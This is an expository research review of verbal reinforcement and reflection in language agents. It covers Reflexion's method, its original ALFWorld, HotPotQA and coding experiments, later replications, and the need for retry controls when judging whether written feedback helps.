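# Verbal reinforcement and reflection in language agents: does written feedback correct what they do?

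## How written feedback reaches a language agent

A language agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or searching a database, and reading their results. Agents now modify code, refund customers and update stock records. When an agent makes a mistake, an easy way to respond is to give the model some text about it, such as an error message, a warning from a second model, a remark from the person who set the task, or the model's own account of what it did wrong. Written feedback is any text about the agent's performance that enters the model's input.

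Written feedback is meant to change how an agent acts without retraining the model. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this called verbal reinforcement, in which the agent comments on its own failed attempt and reads the comment before it tries again. Later studies have found that such text sometimes corrects an agent, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes a sound attempt fail. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how the text reaches the model and what to compare the result with.

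### The agent loop

A program around the model, called the harness, runs the model's actions and controls what text the model reads. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a directory. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

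All the text that the model reads before it produces its next output is its context. In the notation of Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the model receives a context C_k at step k and generates a response G_k, which holds its reasoning and its chosen action. The environment (the files, web pages or simulated rooms in which the agent acts) then returns an observation R_k. In a harness that only ever adds text, the next context is the old one with the response and the observation joined on:

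C_(k+1) = C_k + G_k + R_k

The sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt is a trajectory.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) allowed in a single call. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may fill this window. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it.

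The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output, don't change during a run. Feedback can therefore affect the model only as text it reads. Each new attempt starts with a fresh context, so a comment on the first attempt reaches the second only if the harness copies it there. When compaction shortens the context of a long run, an early message survives only as far as the shorter version preserves it.

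Feedback appended to a conversation leaves the mistaken step in place, so the model reads the mistake and the correction together. Codex handles changes to settings in a similar way. Where possible, it appends a new message instead of editing an old one, because keeping the beginning unchanged lets the server reuse earlier computation. Appended feedback changes the probabilities of what the model writes next, perhaps by a lot or hardly at all, but nothing in the loop ensures that the next action follows from it.

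### Kinds of written feedback

The 2025 survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* divides feedback into internal feedback, which the agent generates itself, and external feedback, which comes from the environment. Dividing external feedback further by source is useful because a program, a second model and a person make different kinds of errors.

A reflection is feedback that the model writes about its own attempt. An environment returns whatever feedback its programmers built in. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, an action that has no effect produces the line "Nothing happens." Feedback can also come from another model. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a small critic model monitored the run, and when it predicted failure, the harness could add a fixed warning that asked the agent to reconsider its approach. A person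 can reply to the agent, like the user in Bolin's example who complains that the diagram Codex has drawn "is missing the bike shed". A guidance message is text from outside the agent that tells it what to change, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The content of feedback can vary independently of its source. At minimum, feedback gives a verdict. *InterFeedback* (2025), which tests models that handle both images and text, compares a bare "correct" or "incorrect" with feedback that adds a detailed explanation. An error message usually gives a little more information than a verdict. When an agent run by Shinn and colleagues searched Wikipedia for a British sitcom, the tool replied that it could not find the page and offered similar entries.

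Written feedback can contain a diagnosis of what caused a failure, an instruction for what to do next, or both. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug, went to a desk that had no lamp, tried to use the lamp anyway and failed. Its reflection contained a diagnosis (it should have looked for the lamp before the mug) and an instruction (next time, go to desk 1 and find the lamp there). On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, still picked up the mug first, then switched on the lamp and succeeded. If the reflection helped, it was probably by giving the lamp's location, since the agent succeeded without following the diagnosis.

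The remaining difference is timing. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), another survey, sorts human feedback by whether it comes before, during or after the task. For corrections the useful division is slightly different:

- during an attempt, like the critic's warning;
- before the next attempt at the same task, like the reflection on the mug and the lamp;
- for later tasks, like the successful plans that an agent system called AdaPlanner archives as skills.

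Feedback given during an attempt must account for what the agent has already done, which may include irreversible actions such as sending an email or issuing a refund. Between attempts, the experimenter can usually reset the environment. A lesson for later tasks is harder to get right because it must fit a situation its writer had not seen.

### What would have happened without the message

When an agent fails, reads a comment on its failure and succeeds on the next attempt, the comment may not be the cause. A second attempt often ends differently from the first even without feedback.

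Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much language agents' results vary between runs when nothing is changed. They ran three models in two harnesses on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times in each configuration, and collected 60,000 trajectories. Within a configuration, the score of a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models to always pick the most likely token did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs under that setting, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with a sentence about searching for a piece of code and eventually failed, while the other continued with a sentence about checking the source and eventually succeeded.

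The most informative number for judging written feedback is the success rate from repetition alone. One of the agents solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in a single attempt and 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts. A study that gave this agent five attempts, wrote it a comment after every failure and kept the first success could report a gain of 18 points even if the comments had no effect. Studies can avoid this error with a retry control, a comparison in which the agent gets the same number of attempts but no reflection or guidance.

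To test a message sent in the middle of a run, we have to compare continuations from the same point. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the simplest form of this comparison, the "null intervention": go back to a decision, change nothing and let the model draw its action again. Canale and Soulis (2026) use a similar idea for scoring in *ReplayRCA*. They restore a failed run to the state before a chosen step, substitute a different action and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo, and count only the difference in success. They test substituted actions rather than messages, but the same control would work for messages.

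Their search for test cases also gives some idea of how often a failure is bad luck. They took 124 failures and had the agents retry each task twice. Only 78 counted as systematic, meaning the agent failed at least two of the three attempts.

So "reliably corrects" has to mean that, over many tasks, agents succeed more often with the message than they would have without it. A single run that succeeds after a message is very little evidence of this. Small differences also take many runs to detect. At the typical variation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the full benchmark for each version of the agent, and a one-point gain takes 36.

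### The break-even condition

A comparison of success rates gives the net effect of a message. Behind it lie two opposite movements, because a message may rescue an attempt that was going to fail and may also derail one that was going to succeed. Vasudev and colleagues state the resulting condition for agents. Run the agent on N tasks without the message and on the same tasks with it, from identical starting conditions, and define:

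- p, the failure probability: the share of tasks that fail without the message;
- r, the recovery rate: the share of those failures that become successes with the message;
- d, the disruption rate: the share of the successes without the message that become failures with it.

There are pN failures to begin with, and the message rescues r·pN of them. There are (1−p)N successes, and the message spoils d·(1−p)N of them. Subtracting and dividing by N gives the change in the success rate:

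change = p·r − (1−p)·d

The change is positive when p·r > d − p·d. Moving the last term to the left gives p·(r + d) > d, and therefore

p > d / (r + d)

Take r = 0.2 and d = 0.1, a message that rescues one failure in five and spoils one success in ten. The threshold is 0.1/0.3, or one third. The same message then harms an agent that rarely fails and helps one that often does:

| Per 100 tasks | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 |
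|---|---|---|
| Failures without the message | 20 | 60 |
| Failures that the message rescues | 4 | 12 |
| Successes without the message | 80 | 40 |
| Successes that the message spoils | 8 | 4 |
| Change in successes | −4 | +8 |

A message whose recovery rate, r, is twice its disruption rate, d, still lowers the better agent's success rate. Vasudev and colleagues remark that the algebra is elementary, but it is easy to forget when an agent improves. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same identity for any extra model call and shows how the required ratio of r to d grows with the agent's success rate. At a success rate of 75 percent, r must be more than three times d. At 95 percent it must be more than 19 times d, so if the message turns more than one success in 19 into a failure, even rescuing every failure would not make up for it. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own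 Revisions?* (2026) raises the same concern about models that revise their own answers, since reasoning models already get most questions right.

The two rates are not fixed traits of a model. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution. With Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers and changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 and got 10 of 173 newly wrong. These are small, older models, so the counts are no guide to how current models use a worked solution, but the rates also vary among newer agents. Across the three that Vasudev and colleagues tested on question answering and assistant tasks, recovery rates ranged from 12 to 25 percent and disruption rates from 15 to 35 percent, which puts the threshold anywhere from about 37 to 75 percent.

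These rates partly reflect noise. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task and runs twice with no message, about half its failures become successes and half its successes become failures, so r and d are both near 0.5. These changes cancel on average, leaving no net change in the success rate. When measured from single pairs of runs, r and d therefore overstate the message's effect in both directions, and the difference in success rates is a safer measure. Running each task several times with and without the message would separate the message's effect from noise.

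Repeating the feedback does not remove the threshold either. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same accounting to each round, adding the share of answers that stay right to the share that change from wrong to right to get the next round's accuracy. If r and d stay constant, the failure rate moves towards d/(r + d) from either side. With the values above, an agent that starts at 60 percent failures goes to 52 and then to about 46, one that starts at 20 percent goes to 24 and then to about 27, and both end up near 33. In the paper, the rates were nearly constant over several rounds for Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, but they may not be for an agent whose context fills up with earlier messages.

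In practice, a system rarely sends a message on every run. An evaluator, which can be a test, a rule, a person or a model, flags the runs that look bad, and only those get a message. The p in the condition is then the share of failures among the flagged runs. In the earlier example, the agent failed 20 of 100 tasks. If the evaluator flags 15 of those failures and 10 of the successes, p is 0.6 among the 25 flagged runs. The message rescues three failures and spoils one success, so the agent gains two tasks, whereas it would lose four if every run got a message. The values of r and d also have to come from flagged runs, since failures that are easy to spot may be easier or harder to repair than the others.

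An evaluator with oracle labels, which are verdicts based on the known correct answer, flags only failures. In that case p is 1, disruption drops out of the formula, and the message cannot lower the score. The correct answer is usually unavailable outside a benchmark, so a gain measured with oracle labels may shrink or become a loss when the evaluator has to guess.

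## The Reflexion method and its original experiments

Shinn and colleagues designed Reflexion as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs fewer attempts and less computation. In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards or penalises a model's attempts and adjusts its weights accordingly. Reflexion replaces the weight update with a written comment on the failure. A reward only indicates how well an attempt went, whereas a comment can also name the action to change. For this reason, Shinn and colleagues compare reflections to a gradient, which gives the direction in which training should move the weights. The comparison is loose because a reflection is only the model's guess at the right direction. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of success.

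### The algorithm

Reflexion has three components, and one language model can fill all three roles with different prompts. The actor attempts the task, the evaluator judges the attempt, and the self-reflection model writes a comment on it. A memory holds the comments from earlier attempts. One round goes as follows:

1. The actor reads the task and the memory, which is empty at first, and produces a trajectory τ_t.
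2. The evaluator computes a score r_t = M_e(τ_t), which in most of the experiments is just success or failure.
3. If the evaluator accepts the trajectory, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise the self-reflection model writes a reflection sr_t, based on the trajectory, the score and the memory.
5. The harness adds sr_t to the memory, drops the oldest reflection if the memory is full, resets the environment and returns to step 1.

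The memory usually holds one to three reflections, because longer prompts would not have fitted into the context windows of 2023. In the experiments with tools, the actor uses ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between writing thoughts and taking actions.

Step 4 is the hard step because a household task may take 30 actions but receive a single "fail" for all of them. The self-reflection model has to identify which action caused the failure, which reinforcement learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. If it picks the wrong action, the mistaken diagnosis stays in the memory and is passed to the actor on the following attempts.

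The evaluator matters as much as the reflection because it determines when the agent gets a comment and when it stops. The loop ends too early if the evaluator accepts a bad attempt, and the agent looks for a mistake that isn't there if it rejects a good one.

### The mug and the lamp in detail

The paper's main example of a useful reflection is the ALFWorld task with the mug and the desk lamp. The reflection's account of what went wrong does not match the full log.

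In the first attempt, the agent planned to find a mug and then a lamp. After searching the drawers, it went to desk 1, where the observation listed both a mug and a lamp. The agent took the mug. It then wrote that it still had to find a lamp and tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, so nothing happened. At desk 2 it saw an alarm clock, a bowl, a second mug and some pencils, wrote that it had found a lamp, and tried twice to use it.

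The agent overlooked a real lamp and then hallucinated one. In its reflection, it mentions neither mistake and blames the order of its search. That order was harmless, because the agent was holding the mug at desk 1 and needed only one more command to finish. The second attempt followed the same order and succeeded in three actions.

The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, which was already in the log of the first attempt, so giving the agent only that observation might have helped just as much. A second attempt without any feedback might also have worked, if the agent had noticed the lamp when it returned to desk 1. Success after a reflection is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, or even that the agent needed one.

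In one example from the question-answering experiment, the agent was asked which role an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* had played in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. It first looked up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's star, who was not in the film's cast list, and wrongly gave his role as the answer. The reflection printed with this example recommends searching for Gorden Kaye, the same search that had produced the wrong answer. On its second attempt, the agent instead looked up Sam Kelly, who was in the cast list, and answered correctly.

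### Household tasks

Shinn and colleagues ran a GPT-3 model on 134 ALFWorld tasks of six types, such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge. The simulator reports when a task is complete but not when an attempt has become hopeless, so they needed another way to decide when the agent should stop and reflect. They tried two evaluators, a language model that classified the attempt and a hand-written rule. The rule stopped the agent if it repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions.

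In the control runs, whenever the hand-written rule stopped the agent, the harness reset the environment and the agent started again without a reflection. With reflections and the same rule, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. The control stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. The paper reports an advantage of 22 percentage points over the control, so the control must have ended near 75 percent, or about 100 tasks.

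Given the same number of trials, the agent solved some 30 more tasks with reflections than without them, which is the paper's best evidence that reflections can help. In the control runs, the agent often acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, and reflections removed almost all of these cases. They also let the agent search a room over several trials, since it could note where it had already looked. Such notes probably suit ALFWorld particularly well because a reset puts everything back where it was, so a note about the location of a lamp stays true. In an environment that changes between attempts, the same note might send the agent to the wrong desk.

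Newer models solve more tasks on the first attempt. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, a paper from October 2026, compares a training method with Reflexion. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 66.1 percent of ALFWorld tasks on the first attempt, 76.0 percent within two attempts and 80.7 percent within three. A model with 14 billion parameters went from 69.5 to 79.6 percent. These results don't include a comparison with plain retries, so the improvement could be due to the reflections, the extra attempts or both.

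### Questions about Wikipedia

HotPotQA is a set of 113,000 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Shinn and colleagues used 100 of them. In one version, a ReAct agent searched Wikipedia for the facts. In another, the model received the relevant passages and only had to reason to the answer in writing (chain of thought). After each attempt, the harness checked whether the answer exactly matched the benchmark's and reported the result, so the evaluator used oracle labels. The agent could retry a question until it had failed three times in a row.

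| Percent correct, without → with Reflexion | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent searching Wikipedia | 30 → 55 | 26 → 38 | 39 → 51 |
| Chain of thought with passages supplied | 60 → 77 | 57 → 71 | 68 → 80 |

The table gives little support for the paper's claim that self-correction emerges in stronger models. With ReAct, GPT-4 corrected 12 of its 61 failures, while the older text-davinci-003 corrected 25 of 70.

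The size of these gains depends on what plain retries would have achieved. Shinn and colleagues reported that no baseline agent ever solved a question it had failed the first time, even with the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model's wording varies, at 0.7. Later work makes this result hard to generalise. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o mini retry 100 HotPotQA questions without reflection. Its score rose from 36 percent to 50 percent within five attempts, so it recovered 14 of 64 failures. At that rate, GPT-4 would have recovered about 13 of its 61 failures in the original experiment, slightly more than it did with reflections. This comparison is rough because the models and the number of attempts differ, but it shows how much the reported gains depend on the baseline's failure to improve.

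A verdict of "incorrect" can also reveal the right answer when there are only two options. In one example from the paper's appendix, the model was asked whether Pete Doherty or Jonny Craig had been in more bands. It answered Doherty and was told that this was incorrect. On the next attempt it counted seven bands for each man but concluded that Craig had been in more.

Shinn and colleagues also tested whether a reflection adds anything to the record of a failure, which the mug example leaves open. In the version with supplied passages, they gave one agent the text of its most recent failed attempt and gave another agent both that text and a reflection. The agent with the reflection scored 8 percentage points higher. That is a difference of eight questions, but the comparison is cleaner than the main result because both agents could see what they had tried before.

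### Computer programs

The programming experiments mainly used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, in Python and in Rust translations. The evaluator had no access to the right answer. Instead, the model wrote its own tests for each problem, and the harness discarded those that were not valid code and kept up to six. The loop ended when a program passed all of them. After a failure, the actor received its previous program, the test results and a single reflection. The benchmark's hidden tests then determined whether the final program was correct.

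| Benchmark | GPT-4, one draft (% solved) | Reflexion (% solved) | Share wrong among programs that passed own tests | Share right among programs that failed own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1 | 91.0 | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0 | 68.0 | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9 | 75.4 | 16% | 51% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1 | 77.1 | 16% | 59% |

On a fifth benchmark, 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, the score rose from 7.5 to 15 percent, or from three problems to six. None of these comparisons controls for retries, since the baseline wrote one draft and the Reflexion agent could write several.

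The paper's most prominent result was the 91 percent on HumanEval, but the loss on MBPP in Python is more instructive. Shinn and colleagues attribute the loss to wrong programs passing the tests the model wrote. Of the programs that passed these tests, 16.3 percent were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval. Once a wrong program passes, the loop ends and the agent cannot repair it.

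This can explain why the agent gained little, but not why its score fell. The same wrong draft would have counted as a failure without Reflexion too. The Rust version of MBPP also had a rate of 16 percent, and its score went up. Unless the three-point drop is noise, the agent must have turned some right programs into wrong ones, because its score fell below that of a single draft.

False alarms are the more likely cause. On MBPP in Python, 59 percent of the programs that failed the model's own tests were correct, and the tests were wrong. Shinn and colleagues considered false alarms less harmful than missed errors, because the agent might recognise the faulty test and keep its program. But of the four benchmarks in the table, the two with the most false alarms have the worst results. If the 59 percent holds for all the drafts that triggered a reflection, then p, the share of flagged programs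 that need repair, is 0.41. Under the break-even condition from the previous section, reflections then help only if the recovery rate is more than 1.4 times the disruption rate. On HumanEval in Python, p is 0.60, so the recovery rate only has to exceed two thirds of the disruption rate.

To measure what each component contributed, Shinn and colleagues removed one at a time on the 50 Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60 percent with a single draft, 60 percent with tests but no reflections, 52 percent with reflections but no tests, and 68 percent with both. Without tests, the agent could not tell when a program was finished, so it kept revising through every round and damaged programs that had been correct.

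The run with tests but no reflections is the closest thing to a retry control in the programming experiments, and it suggests that the reflections helped the agent use the error messages. But the 8-point difference is four problems out of 50. If each problem independently had a 60 percent chance of success, the score would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 problems. Repeated runs on the same problems vary less than this because some problems are easy every time, but a difference of four problems in one comparison could still be luck.

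### Two experiments without a gain

Reflexion did not help on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested the agent on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improvement and its reflections contained nothing useful. They suggest this is because the shop's search engine requires varied and precise queries. In ALFWorld, the observations show the agent what it can do next, while a vague search on Wikipedia often still returns something useful.

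This result varies among newer models. In WebShop tests, Bai and colleagues found that Reflexion beat plain retries with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano but did worse with GLM-4.7-FlashX.

The other failure was with starchat-beta, an open model much weaker than GPT-4. It solved an average of 26 percent of the HumanEval problems over eight runs, both with and without Reflexion. This result is the paper's main support for the view that only strong models can correct themselves. It shows that a weak model may gain nothing from Reflexion, but not that the benefit grows with a model's strength.

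### The effect of never retrying a solved task

In ALFWorld and HotPotQA, the agent stops working on a task once it succeeds, and the task counts as solved from then on. The score after five trials is therefore the share of tasks solved in any of the five, so it cannot fall from one trial to the next, whatever the reflections contain.

A harmful reflection can therefore produce a rising curve. Suppose that an agent has a 30 percent chance of solving any task on a fresh attempt, and that reading its own reflections cuts this to 20 percent:

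| Percent of tasks solved within | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retries | 30 | 51 | 66 |
| Retries with harmful reflections | 30 | 44 | 55 |

The agent with reflections goes from 30 to 55 percent and appears to be learning. The harm is visible only when its scores are compared with the row above. A cumulative score therefore needs a retry control that works. The ALFWorld control rose for six trials before levelling off, while the HotPotQA control stayed flat from the start.

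Stopping at the first success also makes it impossible to see whether reflection disrupts sound attempts, because the agent never reads a reflection on one. In the programming experiments, the agent did read reflections on correct programs, because the model's own tests sometimes rejected them. Those experiments are also the only ones in the paper where Reflexion ended below its baseline, on MBPP in Python and on the Rust problems without tests. An agent working for a real user is usually closer to the programming experiments, since it has no infallible signal for when to stop.

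### A replication

In *MAR*, Ozer, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the HotPotQA and HumanEval experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and logged what the agents wrote. On 100 hard HotPotQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 32 percent with ReAct and 44 percent with Reflexion after five trials. GPT-3.5 gained the same 12 points in the original experiment, going from 26 to 38 percent. This is a fairer comparison than the one Ozer and colleagues make, which is with a rise from 34 to 51 percent in the original. On HumanEval, GPT-4 went from 81.7 to 89.4 percent with one reflection and one retry, and GPT-3.5 from 67.1 to 76.4 percent. Ozer and colleagues write that they ran every program against the benchmark's hidden tests. If those tests also decided which programs got a retry, the agent had better information than in the original experiment.

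The scores largely held up, but many reflections in the logs restated the faulty reasoning of the first attempt, added further errors in support of it or proposed only superficial changes. The retries often reproduced the same program, including its loop and off-by-one error. One task was to add up the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list, in a function named `double_the_difference`. The reflection after a failed attempt was based on a literal reading of the name, that the function should double the difference between the elements, and it led to a second attempt that was further from the goal than the first.

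Ozer and colleagues blame the use of a single model to act, judge and reflect, because it brings the same blind spots to each job. In their version, several copies of the model with different personas, such as a sceptic and a logician, debate the failure, and a judge condenses the debate into one reflection. With GPT-3.5, this raised the score on HotPotQA from 44 to 47 percent and on HumanEval from 76.4 to 82.6 percent, but took about three times as many model calls. The HotPotQA gain of three questions in a hundred is small for that many extra calls. The HumanEval gain is larger, but the debating agents could make three attempts at each problem, while the replication had allowed two.

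The Reflexion logs also show that the oracle labels on HotPotQA are sometimes wrong, because grading requires an exact match. The agent answered "Stone Brewing Co." to a question about a brewery in Escondido, California, and failed because the official answer was "Stone Brewing". It spent the remaining trials looking for a different brewery and ended without a correct answer. The feedback led the agent away from a sound answer, but this didn't affect the score because the benchmark had already counted the first answer as a failure.

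### Reflexion as a baseline for newer models

By 2026, researchers mostly run Reflexion as a baseline for new methods. These experiments show how it performs with models far stronger than GPT-4 was in 2023, though they were not designed to test reflection and they use different versions of the method.

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on simulated physics puzzles, in which the agent places a ball to set other objects in motion. On the two hardest levels, each with 50 puzzles, the model solved none without interacting with the simulator. A ReAct agent with one attempt solved 11.0 percent on one level and 20.0 percent on the other. With Reflexion, which allowed a second attempt after a reflection, the agent solved 21.3 and 32.0 percent.

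The gain may come partly from starting over. The paper gives the length of a Reflexion attempt as 12 steps in one sentence and 25 in another. The Reflexion agent averaged about 20 steps per puzzle even though it failed most puzzles twice, which fits only the lower figure. It seems that both agents had about 25 steps in total, and that the Reflexion agent used them for two short attempts instead of one long one. Abandoning a bad approach halfway through could help in itself, but the experiment had no group that restarted without a reflection, so we can't tell whether it did.

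Smaller models gave mixed results on two easier levels. Qwen2.5 7B improved from 63.3 to 76.0 percent on one and from 12.0 to 27.9 percent on the other. Qwen2.5 3B barely changed on one level and fell from 8.3 to 2.0 percent on the other, a difference of about three puzzles out of 50.

Their experiments with games address one limitation of the original design, because the agent plays each game three times even if it wins. In Mastermind, where the player has to deduce a hidden code, an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b won at least one of its three games in 68.3 percent of cases when it kept the full transcript of the earlier games. When Reflexion replaced the transcript with a short written lesson, the figure dropped to 28.3 percent. The agent with Reflexion won the third game in only 13.3 percent of cases, so it failed in the last game in more than half of the cases where it had won at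 least once. With the full transcript, the agent won the third game in 65.0 percent of cases, close to the 68.3 percent in which it won at least one.

This is probably because Mastermind depends on the exact record of guesses and answers, which a short lesson leaves out. In the 2023 HotPotQA experiment, the reflection was added to the record of the failed attempt and improved the score by 8 points. A reflection that replaces the record can make results much worse. However, with the smaller Qwen3 8B, Reflexion raised the share of Mastermind codes solved at least once from 36.7 to 43.3 percent.

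In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) had an agent that controls lamps, heating and other devices reflect during an attempt instead of between attempts. After every action, a language model checks the trajectory for confused thoughts and repeated errors. If it finds any, the agent writes a reflection and continues without a reset. They compared this with plain ReAct on six models and 250 requests that involved several devices, and scored how closely the agent's commands matched the expected ones on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 mini scored 85.3 with ReAct and 84.7 with Reflexion, and a Grok 4 model scored 88.0 and 87.8. No model's score rose or fell by more than about one point, well within the margin of error. On 25 harder cases, such as power failures and cloud outages, the differences reached five points, but they also went in both directions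 and were within the margin of error. The reflections made no measurable difference for this agent, which had neither a second attempt nor a reliable verdict on whether it had succeeded.

Most of these newer comparisons still lack a control that would separate the effect of the reflection from that of the extra attempt. *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design algorithms that split up large optimisation problems, includes one. After 119 failed first attempts, a retry with a reflection succeeded 94 times and a plain retry succeeded 67 times, but the agent with the reflection could also see its previous program.

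## Retrying with and without a written reflection

In the *DecompGym* comparison, plain retries succeeded after about 70 percent as many failed attempts as retries with a reflection did, so most of the successes with a reflection would probably have happened without it. Knowing what repetition can achieve by itself helps in interpreting other results the same way.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

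Suppose that an agent has the same chance q of solving a task on every attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1−q)^k, so its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1−q)^k

An agent that solves 30 percent of its tasks at the first attempt (q = 0.3) would solve 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 percent, within four attempts (k = 4) without any feedback, as long as an evaluator recognises the successful attempt.

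Real agents gain much less from retrying because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent might have a 60 percent chance on half of its tasks and no chance on the other half, for an average of 30 percent. After four attempts it has solved 97 percent of the easier half and none of the other half, so its score is 49 percent, compared with 76 percent if it had a 30 percent chance on every task. Whenever the chances are unequal, averaging 1 − (1−q)^k over the tasks gives less than putting the average q into the formula.

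The shortfall is large in practice. For the software-repair agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the formula predicts a score of 88 percent within five attempts, but the agent reached only 52.9 percent. For the plain retries that Bai and colleagues ran with GPT-4o mini on HotPotQA, the formula predicts 89 percent, but the actual score was 50 percent.

We have to run a retry control rather than calculate it from the score of a single attempt, because the calculation gives a baseline that hardly any reflection could beat. We should also expect retries to succeed less often than first attempts, since the tasks that remain after a failure are mostly the hard ones.

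### Matched comparisons on older models

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 compared written feedback with simply retrying. Their models are long out of date, but their designs are still useful because each addresses a different part of the problem.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, varied the amount of detail in the feedback. They tested GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle, with 100 puzzles of each kind. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names of actions and conditions disguised, so a plan may contain a step such as "succumb object a".

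A program checked every answer and never made a mistake. In the feedback conditions, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds and could read all its earlier answers and the program's comment on each. The comment gave either only whether the answer was correct, the first error, or a list of all errors. In the control, GPT-4 received only the original question each time.

| Percent solved | One answer | Bare verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
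|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, fresh attempts did about as well as any kind of feedback. In the Game of 24, feedback scored 8 to 10 points higher than 15 fresh attempts but lower than 25 attempts. The comparison with 25 attempts is reasonable because a fresh attempt takes less compute, as the model doesn't have to reread a growing history of failures.

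Blocksworld is the exception. GPT-4 reached 87 percent when told the first error in its plan, well above both controls. When told only whether the plan was correct, it reached 60 percent, less than with 15 fresh attempts. The content of the message clearly mattered here, but the same sort of message had no effect in Mystery Blocksworld, possibly because GPT-4 could work out how to repair a plan about blocks but not one in a disguised vocabulary. If so, how much a correct error message helps depends on how well the model understands the subject.

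Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, keeping the total number of programs fixed. The model wrote a program, and the harness ran the full set of tests. If the program failed, the model read the error message, explained what was wrong and wrote a repaired version. On APPS, a set of introductory to competition-level programming problems, the result depended on how they divided the total between drafts and repairs. When GPT-4 wrote ten drafts and repaired each failed one once, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as with 20 fresh drafts. When it wrote two drafts and repaired each up to ten times, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh drafts.

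Repair seems to work best on a varied set of drafts. Olausson and colleagues suggest that having more drafts makes it more likely that one is close to a correct program. A Reflexion-style agent instead uses its whole budget on one line of attempts. Olausson and colleagues' main count includes programs but not the text of the explanations, which favours repair, but they found the same trends when they counted every token.

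Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, compared Reflexion with baselines that were as simple as possible. They ran each agent five times on the 164 HumanEval problems with a GPT-4 model from April 2024 and added up the bill:

| Agent | Percent solved | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 89.6 | $1.93 |
| Reflexion | 87.8 | $3.90 |
| Up to five drafts | 92.0 | $2.51 |
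| Up to five drafts, with rising temperature | 93.2 | $2.45 |

Reflexion cost about 55 percent more than plain retries and scored lower than a single draft. It trailed by more with a June 2023 version of GPT-4, scoring 80.2 percent against 86.5 for a single draft and 88.8 for plain retries.

These numbers are a reason for caution about Reflexion as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the reflections. The retry agent stopped when a program passed the example tests in the problem description, which are correct. Reflexion relied on tests that the model had written itself, which may have rejected correct programs, as in the original experiments on MBPP. Reflexion might have done better with the example tests, and unreliable tests would have hurt the retry agent.

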